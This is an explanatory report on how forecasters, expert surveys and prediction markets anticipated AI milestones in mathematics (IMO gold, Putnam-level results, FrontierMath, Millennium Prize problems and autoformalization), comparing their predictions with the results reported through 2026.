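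One trader objected that researchers had just reported a gold-level result by running Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, in a program that made it draft and check its solutions. The question's creator rejected this because the researchers had given the model hints and had sampled one solution 20 times. The creator argued that people who already know the answers can steer a model without meaning to, and that in the extreme case they could paste the solutions into the prompt and ask the model to repeat them. The creator offered "yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if someone found a prompting method that took one of these models to gold in 2025 and then came close to gold on the 2026 exam.

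The same experiment complicated Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which stood at 6% after the July announcements. Traders asked whether the program around the model also had to predate the exam, since the question's text referred only to the "AI model". One said that it should, but admitted a financial interest in the answer.

The real-money market recorded by Struct depended partly on a verdict from an inactive committee. The first sentence of its rules promised a "yes" if any AI won gold by the end of 2025, and later sentences named the deciding sources. Someone who read only the first sentence would have thought the July results settled the market. In June, Buzzard had worried that people might have "lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether the Grand Challenge had been met.

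Metaculus had the clearest openness condition. Its question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* opened in March 2021. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes the criteria, which require gold on the most current olympiad, as the bet with Vassar did. The openness condition probably came from the Grand Challenge, which already had one.

The gold medals of 2025 barely changed this forecast. In October 2024, the Metaculus median was July 2026. In November 2025, four months after the medals, it was August 28, 2026, and the middle half of the probability ran from July 15, 2025 to March 2028. So a quarter of the probability was still on dates that had already passed. Some members may have left old forecasts in place, or expected Metaculus to decide later that an open system had qualified.

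The question was still open that November, and no later resolution is known. DeepSeekMath-V2 might qualify, since the 2025 exam was still the current one when it appeared. The quoted criteria don't require the AI to predate the contest, so its late release need not disqualify it. A ruling could still depend on whether public weights alone make a system open-source, and on how long it had to work. HOA with Kimi K3, from October 2026, is a stronger candidate because its code is public too. Neither would meet the stricter openness standard of the AIMO Prize's 2026 competition.

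### What to write down in advance

The rival market on Manifold, with its one-month deadline for results on the 2025 exam, avoided several of these problems. It also set the students' time limit, banned internet access and accepted both formal and natural-language proofs. Its rules did not settle who would grade the proofs or how many attempts an AI could make. A well-drafted question about an AI contest result should specify:

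- which exam counts, what score the AI needs, and whether partial credit counts. Epoch AI found that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of ten years, so a fixed number of solutions is a steadier target than a medal.
- when developers must stop changing the system, when it must take the exam, and when they must report the result. The system includes the prompts and any program around the model.
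- who translates the problems, if the AI receives them in formal language, and whether it must find the answers.
- how much time and outside help the AI may use, how many final solutions it may submit, and whether people may choose among its drafts.
- who marks natural-language proofs, and whether a company's own graders are acceptable if no independent ones take part.
- whether the weights, code and training data must be public, and by what date.
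- who makes the ruling, and what happens if that person stays silent or the developers withhold information.

Strict conditions make a question easier to resolve, but they also make the forecast depend on more than ability. Someone who predicts an open-source gold medal has to guess what companies will publish as well as what their systems can do. It is better to ask about ability and openness separately, because a "no" to the combined question doesn't show which was missing.

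## When did AI researchers expect Putnam-level performance, and when did it arrive?

AI systems reached the level of the best Putnam contestants in late 2025. In 2016, machine-learning researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by about 2050. That forecast comes from a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions, so the answers show how expert opinion changed as AI improved. The surveys described the Putnam milestone in a single sentence, so the terms were much looser than those Christiano wrote for the olympiad wager.

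### The wording

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered. They asked a random subset of respondents about each of 32 milestones, and 45 people gave a forecast for the Putnam.

The milestone was for AI to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". The item described the contest's problems as already solved but challenging even for the strongest young mathematicians. It didn't specify a time limit, who would grade the answers, or whether formal proofs would count. "The best" could also mean either the winner or all five Putnam Fellows.

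Thirty-one people answered another item, on research, which required AI to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" that are "publishable in top mathematics journals today" and to come up with the theorems itself. A system that only proves conjectures made by people would not qualify, however famous the conjectures. Colton read Simon's 1957 prediction the same way.

Respondents estimated when each milestone would be "feasible". In the 2023 survey, this meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). A milestone can therefore become feasible up to a year before anyone reaches it, or earlier if nobody tries.

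### How 45 opinions became one date

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, such as a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 35 and 90% within 55. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, producing a smooth curve that rises from zero in the year of the survey toward 100%, often with a long tail. They then averaged these curves, and the headline forecast is the year when the average reaches 50%.

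Suppose three people think the chance of success within 20 years is 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 20 years away, even though two of the three think success by then is less likely than not.

Averaging curves limits the effect of extreme answers. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper on a related survey, also gives the spread of the 2016 answers for 18 people who named a year for each probability. These are their answers for the Putnam, in years from 2016:

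| Chance of success | Earliest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 15 | 47.5 | 500 |
| 50% | 5 | 11.2 | 35 | 65 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 21.2 | 55 | 142.5 | 1,000 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a mean of 104.6 years for a 50% chance of success, and a single answer of 1,000 years accounts for more than half of that. In an average of the respondents' probability curves, however, that person adds almost nothing to the chance of success in the next few decades.

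Putnam-level performance arrived after about nine and a half years. A quarter of these 18 people gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving within roughly 11 years, so a few were nearly right. But the typical respondent gave it only a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years. A forecast that gives less than 10% to something that happens gets a logarithmic score of −3.3 bits or worse.

With only 18 answers, the median is uncertain. The 5th and 14th ranked answers bound a 97% confidence interval for the median of the wider population. Those answers are close to the quartiles, so another random sample of 18 researchers could plausibly have produced a median anywhere from about 11 to 65 years.

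### The effect of framing

Grace and colleagues asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and named the year for each, as the 18 people in the table did. The other half were given fixed years, such as 10, 25 and 50 years away, and named the probability for each. Fixed years consistently produce later forecasts, although both versions measure points on the same probability curve and should give the same result.

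The clearest figures are for a broader milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, people who saw fixed probabilities gave it even odds of arriving within 17 years, while people who saw fixed years gave it even odds within 34. In 2016, a regression on the natural logarithm of the number of years, controlling for respondents' region, seniority, citations and gender, gave the fixed-probabilities version a coefficient of −0.34, which means it shortened forecasts by about 29% (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71).

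Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecasts even more. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over all occupations only within 122 years. Many respondents probably had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot.

Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence about which framing is more accurate, so they weighted both equally. This choice seems to have made little difference to the 2016 Putnam forecast, because the combined curve crossed 50% at 33.8 years, close to the median of 35 among people who named years.

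### The forecasts of 2016, 2022 and 2023

The next survey, in summer 2022, drew 738 responses, a 17% response rate, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The October 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two and drew 2,778 responses, with about 250 estimates for each task. The table compares the Putnam forecasts with an arrival date of December 2025.

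| Survey and measure | Putnam, 50% chance | Years too late | Theorems for top journals, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, combined curve | 2050 | 24 | 2059 |
| 2016, median answer | 2051 | 25 | 2066 |
| 2022, median answer | 2027 | about 1.5 | 2037 |
| 2023, combined curve | 2033 or earlier | at most 8 | 2045 |

The median answers come from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the first two surveys. They are not interchangeable with the combined curves, which tend to give later dates when some people expect a very long wait. For example, the theorem item's date on the combined curve looks eight years later in 2023 than in 2022, but the answers of people who named years barely changed.

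In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast put six tasks more than ten years away. The Putnam wasn't one of them, so it was expected by 2033 at the latest. It still ranked 30th of the 39 tasks in order of expected date, after folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set and writing a *New York Times* bestseller. The forecast put proving theorems for top journals 22 years away. It put a new item, solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away.

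The researchers surveyed in 2022 missed by only about a year and a half, which looks impressive. Their Putnam forecast had also moved 24 years closer since 2016, while forecasts for most other milestones had moved further away. They had good reason to expect the Putnam result sooner, because OpenAI had announced its prover for school competition problems in February 2022. Part of the change may also be luck, since the 2016 median was so uncertain.

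The median answer in 2022 was 2027, exactly five years away, for 16 of the 32 milestones. One of them was playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which an AI had already achieved in 2019, by Alexander's grading. Five years seems to have been the standard answer for anything that sounded moderately hard. Alexander suspects that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. If so, the researchers deserve credit for seeing that the Putnam was no longer decades away, but not for the precise date.

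Enlarging the survey in 2023 had almost no effect on the Putnam forecast. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared researchers from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues and found that their Putnam dates differed by about three weeks. Among people who named years, the average, excluding extreme answers, was 2.9 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The confidence interval runs from 4.9 years later to 10.8 years earlier, so there may have been no real change.

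### The 2024 exam

In November 2025, DeepSeek tested its natural-language model on the 12 problems from the December 2024 Putnam. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best student.

On points alone, this already beat every human entrant. But the model was tested almost a year after the exam, when solutions had long been online, and it did not have to finish in six hours. The Putnam's graders did not mark its proofs either.

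### The 2025 exam

The next exam, on December 6, 2025, was a much cleaner test. An official Putnam proctor sent Axiom Math each session's problems after the session had begun, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days.

Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the time and length of each proof. Problem A1 took 110 minutes and 652 lines, and A3 took 165 minutes and 1,333 lines. A2 took 185 minutes, five minutes longer than the students' entire morning session, yet Axiom counts it among the eight. Under the students' time limit, AxiomProver's total may have been seven or fewer.

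Lean checked the proofs. In the Lean forum thread *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Zhao (2026) pointed out that Axiom also reports a check with SafeVerify, a program that confirms that a file proves the theorem it was supposed to prove.

Other formal systems soon matched this result or came close. The table combines results from *Goedel-Architect* (2026), Ganguly and colleagues' comparison of November 2026, and *LEAP* (2026), which describes a proving system of that name. Runtimes are totals over all the problems.

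| System | Solved, of 12 | Total runtime |
|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 12 | 2,682 minutes |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 3,889 minutes |
| LEAP | 12, in two attempts | 822 minutes |
| EasyProver | 12 | – |
| Eureka | 12 | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | – |
| Goedel-Architect | 11 | – |
| Aristotle | 9, in two attempts | – |
| Hilbert | 4 | – |

Numina-Lean-Agent was built around Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, rather than a specially trained prover. Eureka did the same work with an open-weight model, at a median cost of about 16 cents per successful proof run.

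These systems depend heavily on the program around the model, which breaks a problem into parts and feeds Lean's error messages back to the model. *LEAP* includes a test without such a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the specialized Goedel-Prover-V2 each had 128 attempts at writing a complete Lean proof for each of the 12 problems, and neither solved any.

### As well as the best humans?

AxiomProver's result meets the survey's wording. Complete solutions to all 12 problems are worth 120 points, which no human can exceed, and the survey item didn't require the AI to finish in six hours. DeepSeek's result came a week or two earlier and also meets the wording, if a test on an old exam counts.

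A stricter reader might want the AI to work under the same conditions as the students. AxiomProver's eight problems would then be worth at most 80 points, since an unfinished Lean proof earns nothing. The top student in 2024 scored 90. Top scores vary with the difficulty of the exam, so 80 points could win one year and miss the top five in another. By that standard, AxiomProver came close in December 2025 but did not clearly succeed.

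Later systems were faster. LEAP averaged about 69 minutes per problem, against 224 for AxiomProver. If it worked on all six problems of a session at once, it could probably solve most of them in three hours. But LEAP's results appeared in June 2026, long after the solutions were public, and one or two problems may have taken much longer than the average.

Formal proofs also don't have to convince a reader, as students' proofs do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, which had tested public models on the 2025 olympiad, had models write prose proofs for the Putnam, which human judges marked for clarity as well as accuracy. Models could cite a theorem without proof if it was famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page, but a proof that cited a result from beyond early university courses scored zero. A Lean proof can use any theorem that is in Lean's library or that the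 system proves itself.

The definition of "feasible", on the other hand, supports an earlier date. Axiom wrote that it built AxiomProver in its first few months as a company, and it was far from the best-resourced laboratory in the field. A large laboratory that set out in December 2024 to win the next Putnam could probably have done so within a year. In that case, the milestone was feasible at the end of 2024, and every error in the table of forecasts grows by about a year.

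The next chance to test an AI under the students' conditions is the 2026 Putnam on December 5. No AI results on it are known as of that day.

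## How did superforecasters and domain experts do on mathematics milestones?

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. They predicted AI's progress in mathematics less accurately than AI experts did, and both groups underestimated it. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups could earn money for accuracy and had months to debate their answers, unlike the researchers who answered Grace's surveys.

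### The MATH contest

The first paid forecasts of AI's mathematical ability came from a smaller contest. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley had built MATH, a benchmark of high school competition problems that are not multiple choice. In August 2021 the best model got 6.9% right. Steinhardt recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on June 30 of each of the next four years, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the question.

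The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, recalled being surprised that the 2025 figure was so high. But Google's language model Minerva already scored 50.3% in June 2022.

Google released that result on the day the question closed. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, because the previous best was about 7%. The 2022 miss was therefore due in large part to the release date, but the 2025 miss was not, because AI had nearly reached the 2025 forecast three years early.

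Hypermind's software may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were, because it limited how wide a probability curve they could draw. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought this made little difference for MATH. He was 90% confident that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software that allowed any curve. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given about a one-in-four chance of a higher score by 2026.

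The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. They predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate tampering.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But no researchers had registered scorable forecasts. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes researchers as better calibrated by the contest's second year. This may only reflect a change in what Steinhardt was comparing. He later explained that he based his first impression of the experts on hallway conversations, but had their formal forecasts in the second year.

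Steinhardt made his own forecast in July 2022, after Minerva appeared. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), this was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, so he had expected a slightly higher score. The Metaculus forecast was slightly higher still, and the result also fell within Hypermind's range.

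These forecasts would have looked too slow if the contest's rules had been looser. The paper that reported the 69.6% result also described a way of choosing among a model's answers that raised accuracy by about another 10%, but this didn't count because it used training data that the rules excluded. The rules also banned calculators.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also answered shorter-term questions, including some on AI and mathematics.

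Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organizers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and how the members of the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. For events after 2030 they couldn't wait for the outcome, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts and earn more the closer they get. Superforecasters were better at this. Hadshar reported the AI results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) and a companion post on AI risk. In the companion post, Hadshar noted that the superforecasters'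 advantage came from predicting one another, which may show only that they belong to a small community and know its opinions. On the AI questions that have since resolved, the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames." Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

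At least on the MATH benchmark, more forecasters changed their minds because of AI news than because of argument. In initial forecasts around July 2022, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the same time, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the later stages. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

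### Scores on olympiad gold and MATH

The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The Brier and logarithmic scores are calculated from them.

| What happened | Forecasters | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | −5.4 bits |
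| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | −3.5 bits |
| The 2024 result on MATH | Superforecasters | 9.3% | 0.823 | −3.4 bits |
| The 2024 result on MATH | Domain experts | 21.4% | 0.618 | −2.2 bits |

All of these scores are much worse than a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The median superforecaster expected olympiad gold in 2035 and the median domain expert expected it in 2030.

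The experts' 8.6% forecast was almost the same as Christiano's 8%, so they would have lost the wager with Yudkowsky by about the same margin. Yudkowsky's 16% scored 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters' forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute counted the gold medals that closed systems won in natural language in July 2025, so in practice its olympiad question required neither Lean nor open-source software. Those conditions don't explain the superforecasters' low forecast of 2.3%. A better explanation is that the question asked for a year. On another date question in the tournament, participants gave the years by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of the event. If the olympiad question worked the same way, 2.3% is below the lowest probability they were asked about, and the exact figure depends on how the institute extended their curves below 5%.

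### How much better were the experts?

The experts outscored the superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the olympiad question and 1.2 bits on the MATH question. They also gave higher probabilities to the actual results on MMLU (25%, against the superforecasters' 7.2%) and on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages (43.5% against 20.1%). Their lead over all four questions was 6 bits, which would be odds of about 65 to 1 in their favor if the questions were independent.

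The evidence is much weaker than that. Better language models drove all four results, so anyone who expected those models to improve quickly would have done well on every question. Also, the benchmark percentages are presumably the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. That measure penalizes only forecasts that were too low, so someone who was certain that every model would get a perfect score would have received full marks.

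The group of AI experts was also small, so a few optimists could make a large difference to its results. In Hadshar's tables, five AI experts answered one question about advanced AI and nine answered another, compared with around 30 superforecasters.

Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

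Simple formulas, including one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, did better than most individual forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula. The institute explained that the formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. They would have been little use for predicting olympiad gold, because that was a yes-or-no outcome.

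Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both climate and AI, but were closer to the truth only in AI. The climate and AI experts were different people, but the pattern suggests that the AI experts did better partly because they were optimistic about their own field, and this time the optimism happened to be justified.

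### FrontierMath

As models neared the maximum score on the MATH benchmark, forecasters turned to a harder one, FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* says its 300 questions range from advanced undergraduate level to problems that challenge Fields Medal winners. Epoch AI gave 23 of them to eight teams of strong students and specialists at MIT, who had four and a half hours and internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 22%, which beat the average team, but the eight teams together solved more.

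In a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The matching Metaculus question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, showed a forecast of 42.4% from 22 forecasters, although they could update their answers during the year.

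The survey's respondents were atypical. Epoch AI associates the survey with the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. People who take that possibility seriously had reason to expect high scores.

A more varied group, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, did worse. The panel, known as LEAP (unrelated to the proving system LEAP), makes forecasts every month. It has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations, according to Tetlock and Karger (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Only 23% of them expected models to have nearly mastered FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

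The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. So most of the panel expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's respondents expected for the end of 2025. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. Todd had not expected a score that high for more than three years (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

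### The Millennium Prize question

The panel also forecast AI's contribution to research. In August and September 2025, it asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million award. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists. The median expert gave:

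- 10% by 2027
- 20% by 2030
- 60% by 2040

In September 2026, a year after the panel answered, AI seems to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the median expert's 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −3.3 bits.

Todd gave a 7% probability by December 2027, slightly lower than the median expert's, even though he had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath. He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

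Machine-learning researchers outside the panel expected a much longer wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The date in Grace's survey the year before was around 2050, so the forecast had not moved earlier despite a year of progress in AI. The panel was forecasting an easier event, because substantial help from AI was enough, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. People who joined a panel on the future of AI seem to have expected more from AI than the average researcher did.

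### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested that when they predicted something within six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months.

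Forecasters also underestimated some AI progress outside mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do software tasks that take people three hours, with an 80% success rate, and it reached that level in April. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Todd also thought his own revenue forecast of $225 billion might be too high.

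Todd's ranking agrees with the 2022 tournament, but it is less rigorous evidence because he chose which forecasts to discuss, graded some of his own informal predictions, and did not calculate a common score for the groups. Progress was also unusually fast during the 18 months, which favors whoever was most optimistic at the start.

Some forecasters instead overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland, whose 2021 forecast for MATH had been far too low, later helped write *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised that estimate to about 75%.

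## Did autoformalization produce a superhuman mathematician by the mid-2020s?

Unlike most of the forecasters so far, Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted how AI would reach a milestone as well as when. In 2019 he argued that autoformalization was the best way to build a superhuman mathematician, and that this could happen within a decade. By the end of 2026, more than two years before the decade was up, AI was solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. But this was mainly because language models had become strong at mathematics in ordinary prose, and autoformalization became practical afterward.

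### The loop

Szegedy's *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, drafted in 2019 and published in 2020, starts by contrasting mathematics with games. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of the right strength, but mathematics has no opponent. A program exploring mathematics alone would have to know which theorems are interesting, and nobody can define that. In the slides for his July 2020 talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy added that such a program's mathematics would be "alien to us" and therefore hard to evaluate.

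The existing literature contains plenty of interesting statements, but almost all of it is in natural language. Szegedy therefore wanted one system to learn translation and proof together. In its simplest form, the loop works like this:

1. **Translate.** The system turns a statement from a textbook or paper into several formal candidates. It needs a rough translator to begin with, and there were few examples to learn from. A book on the Kepler conjecture supplied only a few hundred matched statements. If the first translator is too weak, the loop never starts.
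2. **Prove or refute.** A prover tries to settle each candidate. If the translator mostly produces statements that nobody could prove, the system learns little and eventually stops improving.
3. **Filter.** The system keeps candidates that are true but not trivial, and trains on them. If the filter lets mistranslations through, the translator learns from its own errors and gets worse with every round.
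4. **Repeat.** A better prover can fill larger gaps in written arguments, and a better translator gives the prover more to learn from. The loop could still get stuck at the edge of a field if what the system learned there doesn't carry over to the next one.

Suppose the text contains the theorem that every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded. If the translator drops the word "closed", the prover can refute the translation with 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1. If the translator writes "constant" instead of "continuous", the statement is true but far too easy to prove. Szegedy suggested catching such cases by checking whether the prover could prove the statement without the background results the text relies on.

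He did not expect this simple version to work. A sentence in a paper may depend on a definition in some other book, authors use one word in slightly different senses, and papers contain errors that a human reader corrects without noticing. Szegedy called direct translation "brittle, hard to engineer and unlikely to work" and proposed something more roundabout. One neural network would look at an image of a printed statement p and produce a list of numbers, a(p), as an estimate of what its formal version means. Another would give every formal statement s its own list, e(s), with similar lists for similar meanings. A third would start from known theorems and apply valid rules of inference, looking for a new theorem with

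> e(s) ≈ a(p).

If the match was close and the theorem wasn't trivial, the pair would become training data for the translator. The search would find only proved theorems, so a bad translation would waste effort but wouldn't produce a false theorem. Szegedy still considered the translator the weakest part of the plan and thought it "highly uncertain" how many good matches the system would need at the start.

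Language models soon made direct translation look more promising. In the 2022 paper *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues reported that these models perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems, a result they called surprising.

### Szegedy's dates

Szegedy made two dated predictions in the 2019 draft. He wrote that "in the next decade, we will see machines to surpass humans in general reasoning", and that creating a superhuman mathematician first offered the best chance of this. In his conclusions, he wrote that autoformalization "enables" people to develop "a human level mathematical reasoning engine" in the same period. Both predictions run to the middle of 2029. He attached no probability or stake to either.

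The newsletter essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* quotes a later, weaker version of Szegedy's prediction, that autoformalization "could enable" such an engine within the decade. This version would be true even if nobody built one. The essay also raises the question of which humans "human level" refers to. Szegedy had partly answered this in the draft, where he asked whether an AI could learn to reason as well as the world's best people in most established areas of mathematics.

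He thought human-level or superhuman problem solving would follow very soon after autoformalization succeeded, and that mathematicians would then turn from solving puzzles to posing interesting questions and directing the system. So an AI could fulfil his prediction without choosing its own problems.

Szegedy still favored autoformalization after language models won olympiad gold in natural language. Two months later, he appeared on the TWIML AI podcast as chief scientist of Morph Labs. The summary of the episode, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), contrasts the error-prone informal reasoning of language models with the provably correct reasoning he hoped to get from formal systems.

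### The skeptic's wager

In 2022 Gary Marcus, a writer known for his skepticism about generative AI, addressed a list of five predictions to Elon Musk. According to the Manifold market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, the fifth was that AI in 2029 would still be unable to translate "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" from natural language into a form a computer can check.

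The same task is one of ten in a later bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out the terms on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. To break even on average, Brundage needs the chance of eight or more successes to be 10/11, or about 91%.

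Forecasters thought Brundage had accepted bad odds. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But on a separate question, Metaculus members gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to do the proof task before 2030. The other tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, so Brundage could lose the bet even if AI formalized every published proof.

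The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the proof task and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. Marcus and Brundage then added an easier test, limited to papers whose background is already in formal libraries or can be covered in a certain number of extra pages of reading. They had not yet decided on that number.

| Version | Which proofs | Pass mark | Deadline |
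|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's 2022 prediction | Arbitrary proofs from the literature | None stated | 2029 |
| Manifold's market on it | Proofs posted in 2029 to the mathematics sections of the preprint server arXiv | 75% | End of 2029 |
| The softened task in the bet | 20 papers from different areas, with background in or near existing libraries | 20 out of 20 | End of 2027 |

The Manifold market stood at 83% in May 2026. Its creator will resolve it, while a panel that both men accept will judge the bet.

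### Would AI pass now?

AI is close to meeting the softened terms. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor offer basic prompts that they say can formalize any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib. They had to design special workflows when they began formalizing their own papers in February and March, but by November these were largely unnecessary.

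This is advice from experienced users, though, and requiring 20 successes out of 20 is strict. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To have an even chance of passing, it would have to succeed on almost 97%.

The best measured success rate is lower, on a test that is harder in some ways and easier in others. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, selected from material that Mathlib doesn't cover directly. Experts wrote the formal statements, and the AI had to turn the textbook's proof into Lean and build whatever was missing. With a budget of up to $200 per theorem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 281, or 82%. For 59 of the theorems, none of the nine models tested succeeded. The bet allows far more for the whole task, with ten person-weeks and roughly $1 million of computing,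 or $50,000 per paper.

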